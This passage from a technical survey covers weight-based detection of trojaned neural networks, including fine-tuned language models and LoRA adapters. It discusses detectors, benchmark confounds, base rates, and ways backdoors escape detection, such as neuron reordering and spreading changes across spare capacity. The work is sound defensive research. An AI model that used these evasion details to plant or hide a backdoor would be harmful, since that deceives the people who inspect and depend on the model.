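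The first version took 145 seconds on the digit networks, while the trigger-inversion method Neural Cleanse took 1,346 seconds. But the factorization extracts patterns across a group of models, so a new suspect model requires at least some new fitting before the random forest can classify it.

### Learning only from clean models

All the detectors above need trojaned examples for training. In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) instead learn what clean weights look like and flag anything unusual. They tested this on FaceNet, a face-recognition network. In each trojaned copy, a trigger made the network identify one particular person as another. The row-sum test would probably struggle with this kind of trojan because it affects only one source class.

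The experiment used 30 clean and 22 trojaned networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning changed only the last linear layer and the normalization layer after it. The detector treats the linear layer's 512 by 1,792 weights as an unordered collection of 1,792 vectors and compresses each vector from 512 numbers to 76. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a set of overlapping clusters, to the vectors from 18 clean networks. It multiplies together the probabilities of all of a suspect network's vectors under this mixture and flags the network if the product is too low.

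The best-fitting mixture had 1,792 clusters, one for each vector in a network, so each cluster held an average of one vector from each of the 18 networks. This suggests that each cluster describes the same neuron across networks, which fits the evidence that fine-tuning leaves neurons in place. Because the detector compares whole vectors, it can recognize a neuron even if its position has changed. Sorting all the weights together would lose the information about which weights belong to the same vector.

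The detector separated all 22 trojaned networks from the 12 remaining clean ones, for an AUC of 1.0. The result is promising, but the test was small and the researchers knew which layers could contain the trojan. In practice, an inspector might have to check every layer. The method also needs clean training data and enough computing power to fine-tune a set of clean networks. Because it learns only what is normal for one training procedure, it could flag a harmless network trained with different data or settings.

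The final layer is simpler to compare across networks from random starts, because its rows follow the order of the classes. DFBScanner, the 2026 detector from Yu and colleagues, reads only this layer's weights and biases. It computes a suspicion score for each class and compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models. Reordering the hidden neurons doesn't affect most of its measurements, but each score remains matched to its class. This helps with unbalanced datasets, where some classes may look unusual even in clean models. On the full set of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean models, DFBScanner caught 97% of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones, up from 1% of clean models in the smaller benchmark. Unlike the face-recognition detector, it needs trojaned examples for tuning.

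## How architecture and model size change the features

A weight of 0.5 can be an extreme outlier in one network and ordinary in another. The difference may come from the layer's width, type or random initialization rather than from a trojan. A detector that compares statistics across architectures has to distinguish these effects from those of a trojan.

### Different numbers and kinds of tensors

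VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are both common image classifiers. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights in 32 tensors, while ResNet-50 has about 26 million in 161. Five statistics per tensor give 160 features for VGG-16 and 805 for ResNet-50, so the network with more weights has fewer features. Cutting the longer list to 160 entries would not make the two comparable, because entries in the same position can describe different kinds of tensors. The third tensor of VGG-16 holds convolutional filters, while the third tensor of ResNet-50 holds 64 numbers from a normalization layer.

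Normalization layers account for 106 of ResNet-50's 161 tensors. Such a layer standardizes each channel's output x and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's outputs. Training usually starts with every γ at 1 and every β at 0, so a mean near 1 is normal for a tensor of scales. It would be very unusual for convolutional filters, whose weights average close to zero. If the inspector pools all the weights of a ResNet-50, the scales make up only 0.1% of them but may well determine the maximum.

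The saved file of a ResNet-50 also contains, for each normalization layer, running averages of μ and σ² and a counter of training steps, which bring the number of tensors to 320. If an inspector forgets to remove the counters, the detector's input includes the length of the training run, which could differ between clean and trojaned models for reasons unrelated to the trojan.

Biases usually start at or near zero. Each neuron has only one, so bias statistics are noisier than weight statistics. Language models also have an embedding table, with a row of numbers for each word or piece of a word. In the standard version of RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, the table has about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers and makes up nearly a third of the model. Training mostly adjusts the rows of words that appear in the data, so the rows of rare words can stay close to their starting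 values. A trojan that altered only one trigger word's row would change 0.002% of the table.

### Starting scale and normalization

The initial size of the weights usually depends on how many inputs each neuron has. A neuron with n inputs adds up n products, so with random weights the variance of the sum is n times the variance of one product. Wider layers therefore need smaller weights to keep their outputs at the same scale. ReLU also sets about half of the outputs to zero, which halves their average square. To compensate for both effects, a common rule called He initialization draws the weights with a standard deviation of

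s = √(2/n)

In the *BadNets* digit classifier, each first-layer filter has 25 inputs, which gives a standard deviation of 0.28. Each second-layer filter has 400 inputs, which gives 0.07. A weight of 0.5 would be within two standard deviations of zero in the first layer and seven standard deviations away in the second.

Other initialization rules give different scales. By default, PyTorch draws the weights of a fully connected layer uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their standard deviation is about 2.4 times smaller than under He initialization, and their kurtosis is 1.8 instead of 3. BERT and many similar language models start with a standard deviation of 0.02 regardless of layer width. Trained layers often keep some trace of their initial distribution, so two clean models with identical architectures can have different statistics because their developers used different software settings.

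Normalization makes the scale of the weights harder to interpret. If a normalization layer directly follows a convolutional layer, doubling all the convolutional weights doubles the outputs x, but also their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The normalized value (x − μ)/σ therefore stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. The maximum, standard deviation and norms of the layer's weights all double, with almost no effect on what the network computes. In these layers, the size of the weights mostly reflects training settings such as the learning rate and any penalty on large weights.

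Skewness and kurtosis don't change if every weight doubles. But the normalization layers in a ResNet standardize each channel separately, so doubling the weights of only one filter would leave the network's output unchanged while changing the layer's kurtosis.

### A calculation for narrow and wide layers

An idealized calculation shows how width alone affects the features. A layer has n inputs and n neurons, and its n² weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2/n). A trojan raises 100 of the weights by 0.2 each.

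The layer's mean weight rises by 20/n². By chance, the mean of n² such weights typically differs from zero by one standard error, which is √(2/n)/n. The shift is therefore 14.1/√n standard errors, so it becomes harder to see as the layer gets wider.

| | n = 64 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 4,096 | 1,048,576 |
| Standard deviation | 0.177 | 0.044 |
| Shift of the mean, in standard errors | 1.8 | 0.44 |
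| Typical largest weight before the change | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Expected weights above 0.2 before the change | 528 | 3 |
| Expected weights above 0.2 after the change | 565 | 53 |

The shift in the mean would be barely detectable in the narrow layer and undetectable in the wide one. The tail of the histogram gives the opposite result. In the narrow layer, the count above 0.2 rises by 37, less than twice its normal random variation. In the wide layer, it rises from 3 to 53, which is easy to detect.

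A single altered weight of 0.5 is 2.8 standard deviations from zero in the narrow layer, where about ten ordinary weights would be larger. In the wide layer, it is 11 standard deviations from zero and more than twice the typical maximum. Changes in wider layers are therefore harder to detect from averages but can be easier to detect from extreme values.

This advantage disappears if the attacker spreads the change across many weights. Suppose the trigger sets all n inputs of a neuron to 1, and the trojan needs to add 1.0 to that neuron's sum. Raising each of its weights by 1/n is enough. That is 0.09 standard deviations per weight in the narrow layer and 0.02 in the wide one, so neither the mean nor the maximum would reveal it. The sum of the neuron's weights still rises by 1.0, and the normal variation in that sum is 1.4 at either width. Statistics for each neuron therefore keep the signal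 as the layer grows, but the signal is weak, and the inspector has to look for it among 1,024 neurons instead of 64.

In real layers, training makes weights depend on each other and usually gives them longer tails than a normal distribution, so a weight of 0.5 may stand out less than calculated.

### Making different architectures comparable

The simplest remedy is to train a separate detector for each architecture. Huster and colleagues treat two models as having the same architecture if their layers have the same types and connections and their tensors match in number and size. Separate detectors keep each feature's meaning fixed, but they require many labelled models. Huster and colleagues recommend roughly 50 per detector. TrojAI's round 9 had nine combinations of task and architecture, so it would have needed about 450, more than twice as many as it supplied. This approach also provides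 no detector for a model with a new architecture.

A strict definition of architecture would also separate two networks that differ only in their number of classes. To avoid this, Huster and colleagues drop the few tensors whose sizes differ, such as the final weights and biases. A detector could lose a lot of useful information this way, because the row-sum test uses the final layer to detect trojans. When Unterthiner and colleagues predicted networks' accuracy, the last layer's weights and biases alone gave an R² of 0.969, compared with 0.970 for all the parameters. However, other layers may carry much of the same information, and predicting accuracy is a different task from detecting trojans.

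Summary statistics allow the final layer to be kept, since a layer with 10 classes and one with 43 both produce five numbers. These numbers still aren't fully comparable. With 512 inputs, the 10-class layer has 5,120 weights and the 43-class layer has 22,016. If the weights were normally distributed, the largest would typically be 3.7 standard deviations above the mean in the first layer and 4.1 in the second, so the extra classes alone raise the maximum. A quantile such as 0.999 is less affected because it refers to a fixed fraction of the weights.

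Dividing each tensor by its standard deviation removes differences in the overall size of the weights. Two versions of Huster and colleagues' detector differ only in whether they include this step. Both sort the weights and use no reference model. The table shows their AUCs.

| Round | Task | Rescaled | Not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.98 | 0.93 |
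| 13 | Object detection | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Rescaling helped by 0.05 to 0.08 in three rounds and made little difference in the others. Because the detector has a separate classifier for each architecture, this shows that differences in scale interfere with detection even among models with the same architecture, but not that rescaling makes a ResNet comparable with a VGG. Rescaling would also hide a trojan whose main effect was to enlarge a whole tensor.

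An inspector can instead pool the features over layers, as SRI does, so that the detector can take input from a network of any depth. Pooling loses information about which layer is unusual. When Unterthiner and colleagues replaced their layer statistics with seven statistics for the whole network, the R² of gradient-boosted trees fell by only 0.07, but that of a simple linear model fell from 0.727 to 0.186. Pooling therefore does the least harm when the classifier can learn complicated combinations of the few remaining features.

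Some properties of weights carry over between architectures. Unterthiner and colleagues report that a predictor trained on very small convolutional networks could rank much larger ResNets by accuracy fairly well from their weights. A trojan probably affects the weights less than poor training does, so this is only modest evidence that a universal trojan detector could work. A compromise would be to pool the tensors by type, with separate statistics for filters, normalization scales, biases and embeddings. This would at least put scales near 1 and filter weights near 0 in separate histograms.

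None of these remedies works well for differences caused by compression. Developers often shrink a finished model by pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, or by quantization, which rounds weights to a small set of values. If pruning sets 90% of a tensor's weights to zero, the median and usually both quartiles become zero. Eight-bit quantization leaves at most 256 distinct values, so a histogram with narrow bins can have regular gaps. Reese and colleagues warn that such changes can look like the traces of a trojan or hide them.

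### The spare-capacity hypothesis

Trojans may also be harder to detect in larger networks. Reese and colleagues argue that if a network needs all its weights for its main task, an attacker has to change weights that matter to that task, and those changes should stand out. If the network has far more weights than it needs, the attacker can spread the trojan over many small changes, which are hard to distinguish from the random variation of weights that have little effect.

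The hypothesis is about the network's size relative to the difficulty of its task. The number of weights is only a rough measure of spare capacity, because a large network with a hard task could have less of it than a small network with an easy one.

With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, the ICSI team's detector became less accurate as the models grew. The team thinks the trend is plausible but advises caution, because larger models also produce more features, which makes overfitting more likely. The detector could therefore do worse on large models even if their trojans were no better hidden. The width calculation suggests another possible cause, which is that a fixed number of altered weights shifts a wide layer's mean less than a narrow one's, whether or not the wide layer has spare capacity.

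ICSI also cautions that different architectures aren't strictly comparable because, for example, trojans may leave clearer signals in networks like ResNet than in networks like VGG. In retests, the row-average method likewise performed far better on ResNet-18 than on VGG-16. The method uses only the final layer, so the retests provide little evidence about size, but they show that someone comparing a small ResNet with a large VGG could easily mistake an effect of design for an effect of size.

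Huster and colleagues found some support for the hypothesis in round 9, where the models performed three language tasks. Question answering was the hardest task for their detector. On that task, it did better with Electra and DistilBERT than with RoBERTa, which they describe as more complex. The standard DistilBERT has about 66 million weights, roughly half as many as RoBERTa. However, the three architectures also differ in vocabulary and pretraining, so size may not be the reason.

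### Results by architecture in other rounds

The TrojAI test team looked for such patterns across the competition. For each round, it selected the better detectors and trained a decision tree to imitate each one, using properties of the suspect models such as architecture, trigger type and number of training epochs. It then estimated how much each property affected the detector's accuracy. The results are only indirect evidence about weight statistics because the selected detectors included both weight-analysis and trigger-inversion methods.

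In most of the image, object-detection and language rounds the team analysed, architecture shifted accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, even in round 9, where the team analysed 25 detectors. The difference that Huster and colleagues found on question answering may therefore be specific to their method or to that task.

Round 11 had clearer differences, at least for some teams. These are the shares of models that three teams' detectors classified correctly:

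| Team | MobileNet v2 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Perspecta-IUB | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| SRI | 84% | 83% | 76% |

Two of the three teams did worst on MobileNet v2, which has only about 3.5 million weights. This suggests that the number of weights is not the main factor, since the smallest model should otherwise have been the easiest. The margins of error in the TrojAI report are about one to three points for ICSI and Perspecta-IUB, but they were calculated as if every prediction were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because 18 versions of ICSI's detector were tested on the same 72 MobileNets.

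The choice of features can change how architectures rank by detection AUC. Of the three architectures, MobileNet gave Huster and colleagues' detector its lowest AUC when the weights were kept in their original order and its highest when they were sorted.

Round 15 fits the hypothesis better. The selected detectors classified 94% of MobileBERT models correctly, about 82% of models with the third architecture, and only 74% of TinyRoBERTa models. Despite its name, the usual TinyRoBERTa has about 80 million weights, three times as many as MobileBERT. It also has far fewer layers, so the result could come from depth or design rather than size.

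Deeper networks were harder for detectors to judge in two rounds and easier in a third. In round 12, detectors correctly judged 90% of PDF classifiers with fewer than seven layers and 83% of deeper ones, but only 19 of the 120 models had seven or more layers, so a few unusual models could have produced that difference. In round 17, which used malware detectors for Android apps, accuracy was higher on networks with at least five layers (95%) than on shallower ones (87%). In a reinforcement-learning round in October 2024, accuracy was lower on deeper networks (84% against 95%), but it was also lower on narrower ones (85% against 94%).

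Activation functions had equally inconsistent effects. Networks with tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU that also produces negative outputs, were easier to classify than the others in round 12 and harder in round 17. So a rule about depth or activation learned from one set of models could be wrong for another.

The number of classes is a more interesting test because it changes the difficulty of the task without changing the network much. Fewer classes should usually mean an easier task and more spare capacity. In round 11, the selected detectors were right about 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of models with more. In round 13, they were right about 73% of models with fewer than six classes and 83% of the rest. Both results fit the hypothesis. But most of the detectors analysed in round 13 came from a team that used trigger inversion. In round 4, one team struggled more with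 few classes and another with many. The inspector also has fewer output rows to compare when a model has fewer classes, which could by itself make detection harder.

### Measuring how much of a network is in use

Counting weights or classes is a crude way to estimate spare capacity. A chapter of the TrojAI report on capacity and detection proposes a more direct measure, based on which neurons in a layer have a positive output. A layer of eight neurons has 2⁸, or 256, possible on-off patterns. The researchers run the training data through the network and calculate, for each class and layer,

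D = Σ q log₂ q + log₂(n/m)

where q is the share of the class's inputs that produce a given pattern, n is the number of possible patterns and m is the number of classes. If a class in a two-class network uses k patterns equally often, D is 7 − log₂ k for this layer. A class that uses four patterns scores 5, and one that uses eight scores 4. Higher values mean that more of the layer's capacity is idle. Adding a ninth neuron that creates no new patterns would raise D by 1.

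The researchers expected a trojan to take up some of the idle patterns and lower D for the class that contains it. They simulated this in networks with six hidden layers of eight neurons, which sorted dots on a plane into blue and orange. Planting an orange trojan inside the blue region lowered D for blue by at least 0.45 and raised it for orange by at least 0.70. A trojan 2.25 times as large had an effect about 2.3 times as large.

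The smaller of these differences is barely distinguishable from noise, because retraining a network from a new random start typically changed D by up to about 0.46. A trojan caused much smaller differences when the dots formed a more complicated spiral pattern. The researchers also compared each trojaned network with a clean counterpart, which an inspector would rarely have.

A related measure, applied to traffic-sign classifiers, describes how evenly each part of a ResNet-101 uses its possible patterns. Some values appeared in three trojaned models but not in the one clean model, mainly in the early layers. Four models are too few to establish a reliable sign of a trojan. The measurement also takes a lot of time and memory. Processing 2,500 images took about 24 minutes and up to 141 gigabytes of memory for one model.

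Both methods run the network, so neither is weight analysis. Researchers could still use them to help test the spare-capacity hypothesis by measuring idle capacity in networks of several widths and checking whether it predicts a weight-based detector's errors. The trojan comparisons above can't test this because each used a single network size.

Huster and colleagues suggest using the hypothesis as a defence by training models with little more capacity than their task requires, but they have not tested this. The defence would suit a customer who orders a model and specifies its architecture, as in the *BadNets* scenario, but not someone who downloads a finished model. The customer might also have to accept lower accuracy, because networks with spare capacity are often easier to train well.

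## When the tested models come from a different source

Two models with the same architecture can have quite different weight statistics if different people trained them. If the clean and trojaned models in a detector's training population also differ in how long they trained or on what data, the detector may learn that difference instead of the trojan. Testing the detector on held-out models from the same population won't reveal the mistake.

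### Confounding by the training recipe

Suppose a detector uses a single feature, the standard deviation of one layer's weights. Suppose also that a trojan raises this feature by 0.002 and that doubling the length of training raises it by 0.006.

| | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.100 | 0.106 |
| Trojaned | 0.102 | 0.108 |

If all the clean models in the population had short training and all the trojaned ones had long training, a threshold of 0.104 would separate them perfectly, and the AUC would be 1.0 on held-out models too. But the detector would flag clean models with long training and miss trojaned models with short training, because it would only measure training length.

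Suppose that all the labelled models had short training. The best threshold would be 0.101, and the detector would be responding to the trojan itself. It would still flag every model with long training, whether clean or trojaned. Matching the clean and trojaned models on training length removes the confound, but it doesn't make the detector reliable on models from a different source.

If the population contained all four kinds of model in equal numbers, the AUC would be 0.75, because the trojaned model has the higher value in three of the four possible pairs. That figure is a more realistic estimate of how useful the feature is when training length varies. Adding a second feature that reflects training length would let the detector correct for it.

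The two groups can easily come to differ without anyone intending it:

| Difference | How it can arise | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | The attack works best at a rate that the clean models don't use | Draw both groups' rates from the same range |
| Length of training | Poisoned examples enlarge the dataset, so each pass takes more steps | Match the number of steps |
| Data mix | Only the trojaned models see images with the trigger | Show clean models the same images with correct labels |
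| Stopping rule | Training continues until the trigger works, which has no equivalent for a clean model | Fix the length in advance |
| Starting weights | The clean models come from a public repository and the trojaned ones from a laboratory | Start both groups in the same way |

### Tests that vary the recipe

Few studies of weight-based detectors include such controls, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does. Its method looks for words, or pieces of words, on which a language model's fine-tuning had an unusually strong effect. It flags a model whose score exceeds the highest score among held-out clean models.

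Two of the six clean models in one test, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, exceeded this threshold by 5% and 6%. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight differences to the typical size for clean models, which removed both false alarms without missing any trojaned models. Rescaling also lowered the score of one model trained at twice the usual rate from 23 times the threshold to 11 times, so about half of its original score came from the learning rate. The test supports rescaling, but with only six clean models, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms even if the true false-alarm rate were 39%.

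Training length is also a possible confound in the experiment. The trojaned models trained on 12 examples per fact and the clean ones on eight, for the same number of passes, so the trojaned models took about 50% more steps. Training length alone can't explain the method's success, because the word the method ranked highest was usually part of the trigger, but the extra steps may have widened the gap between the scores.

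Bulut (2026) controlled for the data mix in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* The trojan made a small language model write code that contacted a wrong web address ending in ".invalid". A larger language model read a one-page summary of the weight differences and judged whether the fine-tuning had added anything suspicious. It flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models and 7 of 320 clean ones. Bulut also trained clean models on answers that contained ".invalid" just as often, but only where the task asked for it. The larger model flagged 2 of 320 models in one such group and 3 of 320 in another.

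This control is weaker than it looks because the word "invalid" appeared in only 2 of the 736 summaries of such models, so the reviewer rarely had a chance to make the mistake. The result is better evidence about the summary, which seems to leave out words that a model merely saw in training. Bulut did not test the effect of using clean comparison models from a different recipe.

Even a setting unrelated to the data can make a threshold useless. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied LoRA adapters, which store the result of fine-tuning as small matrices added to the original model. An adapter's rank determines the size of these matrices. One statistic, which measures how much the size of the update varies across the network, perfectly separated clean and trojaned adapters at each of three ranks. But the threshold chosen at rank 16 caught none of the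 trojaned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each rank, since the rank is listed in the adapter's configuration file.

The random seed is harder to correct for. When Lelle moved from a model with 1.5 billion weights to one with 7 billion, the AUC of the same statistic fell from 1.00 to 0.65. In the larger model, the seed affected the weights more than the poisoning did. A new threshold wouldn't help, because the detector no longer ranked the adapters well. The AUC of 0.65 is a rough estimate, since the larger model had only four clean adapters.

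Other tests change only part of the training setup. The held-out adapters in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) had new random seeds, but their data sources and range of poisoning rates matched those of the adapters used to build the detector. This shows that the detector did not just memorize individual adapters, but not how well it would work on an adapter trained on unfamiliar data. *ArcGen* (2025) changed the data by training its detector on models of ten image classes that did not overlap with those of the tested models. Its AUC was up to 14% higher than that of an older detector, but *ArcGen* classifies models by their outputs, so the result doesn't apply to weight statistics.

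### Training intensity in language models

Yan and colleagues report the clearest failure of simple weight statistics on models from a new source. Their detector was a random forest that used five summary statistics per layer, such as the minimum and the mean. They trained 100 models, half of them trojaned, with training settings drawn from the ranges that TrojAI used. They used 80 of these models to fit the forest and 20 to choose the forest's settings.

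The first test used a standard benchmark, the 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's round 9. The weight-statistics detector caught 69% of the trojaned models and flagged none of the clean ones. That was competitive with two trigger-inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS, which caught 81% and 69%, with false-alarm rates of 4% and 17%.

The researchers then trained new trojaned versions of RoBERTa on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and recognizing hate speech in forum posts (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They also varied the training intensity, or how strongly the model learned from the poisoned data. People who build benchmarks tend to choose settings that produce an effective trojan with little compute, so the usual settings may cover only a small part of what an inspector could encounter.

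In one setting on the hate-speech task, the random forest's detection rate fell from 100% to 0% when models were trained at an intensity outside the usual range. Across all the tests, such models still had an attack success rate of at least 74% and a clean accuracy of 91–95%. The problem also affected trigger inversion. Yan and colleagues compared three detectors on two datasets with three triggers. Each of the two departures from the usual intensity made detection harder in 12 of the 18 combinations.

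A map of the random forest's features suggests why it failed. The models it missed lay far from the trojaned models it had trained on. Decision trees handle this kind of shift badly because they can't extrapolate. If the highest threshold for a feature is 0.8, a tree treats 0.81 and 8.0 the same way, even if no training value exceeded 1.0.

These tests lack an important control, clean models trained at the same intensity. The researchers report only how many trojaned models the detectors caught, so the results don't show whether the trojan's traces had disappeared from the statistics or the shift had moved every model to the clean side of the threshold. In the second case, the statistics could still rank trojaned models above clean ones from the same source, and a new threshold might be enough to detect them.

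Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on models with a wider range of intensities, though they did not test this. Such training would probably help with ordinary variation between developers. An adversary who knows which features a detector uses can also try to keep those features normal. Abbasi and colleagues call for testing defences against attackers who adapt.

### Detectors on other TrojAI rounds

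The TrojAI test team checked how well detectors work outside the round they were built for. It took image-classification detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4, which ran between August 2020 and February 2021, and tested each on the models from all three rounds. The detectors used several methods, including trigger inversion, but the team grouped the results by competitor instead of by method. The results therefore show how hard the problem is in general, but not how well detectors based on weight statistics transfer.

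Most detectors did much worse on other rounds. Two teams did well on round 2, but their detectors worked only slightly on round 3, and one of the two did poorly on round 4. One team that did well on round 3 did poorly on both other rounds. Another had several detectors that also worked on round 2, but none that worked well on round 4. In round 4, that same team produced detectors that did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

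The test team sees this last result as a success because one competitor's detectors became more general over time. However, those later detectors were tested on earlier rounds, and their developers had already worked with labelled models from those rounds. An inspector needs a detector that works on models nobody has labelled yet. Testing the round 2 and round 3 detectors on the round 4 models is a better test of that, and none of them worked well. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier had a similar problem on round 13, where the training and test models differed.

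These tests were scored by cross-entropy, so some of the failures may reflect overconfident probabilities rather than poor rankings. The team later tried to run older detectors on round 11, but the newer models failed to load because a software library had changed.

Detection accuracy also varied with training length within a single round. In the object-detection round of August 2022, the better detectors correctly judged 94% of models trained for fewer than four passes through the data and 75% of those trained for longer. In round 9, accuracy was higher for models trained for at least 26 passes, but that accuracy is based on only 75 judgments. In another language round, the number of passes made almost no difference. The number of passes depended partly on when training stopped, so other properties of the models could explain these patterns.

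### Trojans that work only some of the time

A trojan with a low attack success rate might leave weaker traces in the weights. Most test populations contain few such trojans because researchers select for reliable ones. In one round on large language models, TrojAI accepted only models whose trojans worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs.

The test team's results on less reliable trojans are mixed. In round 9, the better detectors correctly judged 90% of the models that scored at least 98.8 out of 100 on triggered test data, but only 72% of those with lower scores. In the August 2022 object-detection round, they correctly judged 88% of the models with higher scores on triggered images and 75% of the others. Round 13 showed the reverse, with 72% accuracy for the higher-scoring models and 91% for the others. In a reinforcement-learning round in 2024, accuracy was 85% for trojans that always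 worked and 89% for the rest. These detectors were again of several kinds, so the figures don't show whether less reliable trojans are harder to find from weight statistics.

Weak trojans also make it unclear which models to label as trojaned. In Lelle's first tests on the smaller model, adapters trained on up to ten poisoned examples let through at most 2% of triggered inputs, about the same as a clean adapter, so the attempt to plant a trojan had failed. A detector that flags such an adapter has correctly detected poisoned training data, even though the adapter doesn't behave as if it were trojaned. Bulut avoided this problem by checking each model's behaviour first and counting only the trojans that worked, which were 47 of 48 for the main attack.

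### Clean models with unusual weights

Compression can make a clean model look suspicious. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution and a developer prunes the smallest 90%, the standard deviation falls by about a third and the kurtosis rises from 3 to 11.6. A detector might flag the high kurtosis as a sign of a few planted weights, even though pruning did not enlarge any weights.

Eight-bit quantization can leave gaps in a fine histogram, but it barely affects the summary statistics. Rounding the weights of a large layer to 256 evenly spaced values between their minimum and maximum would leave the extremes unchanged and typically change the standard deviation by less than 0.01%. The kurtosis would also barely change. Coarser rounding, such as to 16 values, can distort the summary statistics too.

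An inspector who knows how the developer compressed a model can apply the same compression to the labelled models before computing their features. Without that information, the inspector would be wise to treat a high score on a heavily pruned model as weak evidence of a trojan. The same applies to a model trained with an unusual learning rate, on unbalanced data or from an unfamiliar starting point.

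### Base rates

False alarms matter more in practice than in most experiments, because about half of the models in a typical test population have a trojan. Among the models that people download, the share is probably far smaller. If p is the share of models with a trojan, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged models that really have a trojan is

dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

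The row-average test caught 98% of trojans with polygon triggers and flagged about 4% of clean models. Suppose an inspector applies a detector with these rates to 100,000 models, 100 of which have trojans. The detector catches 98 of the trojaned models and also flags 3,996 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 98 of the 4,094 flagged models, or 2.4%, have a trojan.

| Share of models with a trojan | Share of flagged models with a trojan |
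|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |

The AUC would be the same in every row, since it doesn't depend on how common trojans are. A high AUC on a balanced test set is therefore a poor predictor of what fraction of alarms will be correct.

The detector would still be useful as a first filter, because it would reduce the number of models that need a slower check from 100,000 to about 4,100 and miss only two trojans. If a second test had the same error rates and made its errors independently, 38% of the models flagged by both would have a trojan. Two detectors based on weight statistics would probably do worse, because both could wrongly flag a clean model with an unusual training recipe. Trigger inversion is a better second step, since it relies on different evidence.

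If 1 in 1,000 models has a trojan, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flagged models to be trojaned. Even with no false alarms, an inspector would need to test about 3,000 clean models to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The round 9 benchmark that Yan and colleagues used had 70 clean models, so their result of no false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to 4%. The 3,000 models would also have to come from the same mix of sources as the models the inspector plans to check, because a false-alarm rate measured on one training recipe may not hold for another.

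## Statistics of weight changes in fine-tuned language models

Many language models that people download are fine-tuned versions of a public model. An inspector who has the original can subtract its weights and examine only the changes. Most weight-based work on language models in 2026 takes this approach, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that a trojan is very hard to see in the full tensors. In Khilar's small language models, ordinary fine-tuning changed the early layers by about 0.1% of the original weights' norm.

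Suppose a tensor's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, and fine-tuning adds changes uncorrelated with those weights, with a standard deviation of 0.00002. A trojan that makes these changes 10% larger raises the standard deviation of the weight difference by 10%, but raises the full tensor's by only about 0.00001%.

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's works only if the neurons are in the same order in both. Fine-tuning usually preserves the order, but an attacker can reorder the neurons afterwards without changing what the model does. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on trojaned versions of the language model Qwen3.5-4B. Reordering hid the trojans from their weight-based methods, but not from methods that run both models and compare their activations or outputs. An inspector could probably undo the reordering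 by matching each neuron with the most similar one in the original model, since fine-tuning changes each neuron very little.

### LoRA adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It freezes the original weight matrix W and learns two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d_out by d_in matrix, then B is d_out by r and A is r by d_in, where r is the rank. A 1,536 by 1,536 matrix has about 2.4 million weights, but a rank-16 update to it needs only 49,152 numbers. The file that contains all the B and A matrices is the adapter. Because BA is already the weight difference, the inspector doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights.

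Each matrix that an adapter changes is called a module. In a transformer, the modules are usually the query, key, value and output matrices of attention, which passes information between words, and the gate, up and down matrices of the MLP, which then processes each word separately.

A small rank-2 example shows how to compute the statistics of one module:

```
B =  0.3  0.0     A =  0.6  0.0  0.8  0.0
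     0.4  0.0          0.0  1.0  0.0  0.0
     0.0  0.1

BA = 0.18  0.00  0.24  0.00
     0.24  0.00  0.32  0.00
     0.00  0.10  0.00  0.00
```

The Frobenius norm of BA is 0.51. Dividing it by √(3 × 4) gives the root-mean-square change of a single weight, 0.147, which can be compared across modules of different sizes. The two singular values are 0.5 and 0.1, so the larger accounts for 83% of their sum. The entropy of the two shares, 83% and 17%, is 0.45, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for two equal values. Doubling B would double the norm and the singular values but leave the shares and the entropy unchanged.

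Software usually multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor as well. The inspector should include it when comparing adapters that use different factors.

### Adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, another version of *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, built detectors for adapters of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The adapters had rank 16 and changed the four attention matrices of the 21st layer only. For each matrix, they computed five statistics of the weight change BA: the largest singular value, its share of the sum of the singular values, the entropy of the singular values, the Frobenius norm, and the kurtosis of the entries. They passed the resulting 20 features per adapter to a logistic regression.

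They trained a separate detector for each model family. All three classified every held-out adapter correctly, but the held-out adapters were very similar to those used to build the detectors:

| | Used to build each detector | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 400, from eight datasets | 50, from four of the same datasets |
| Trojaned adapters | 100 | 50 |
| Triggers | "cf" and "Important update:" | The same two |
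| Share of poisoned data | 1%, 3% or 5% | The same range |
| Random seeds | One set | A different set |

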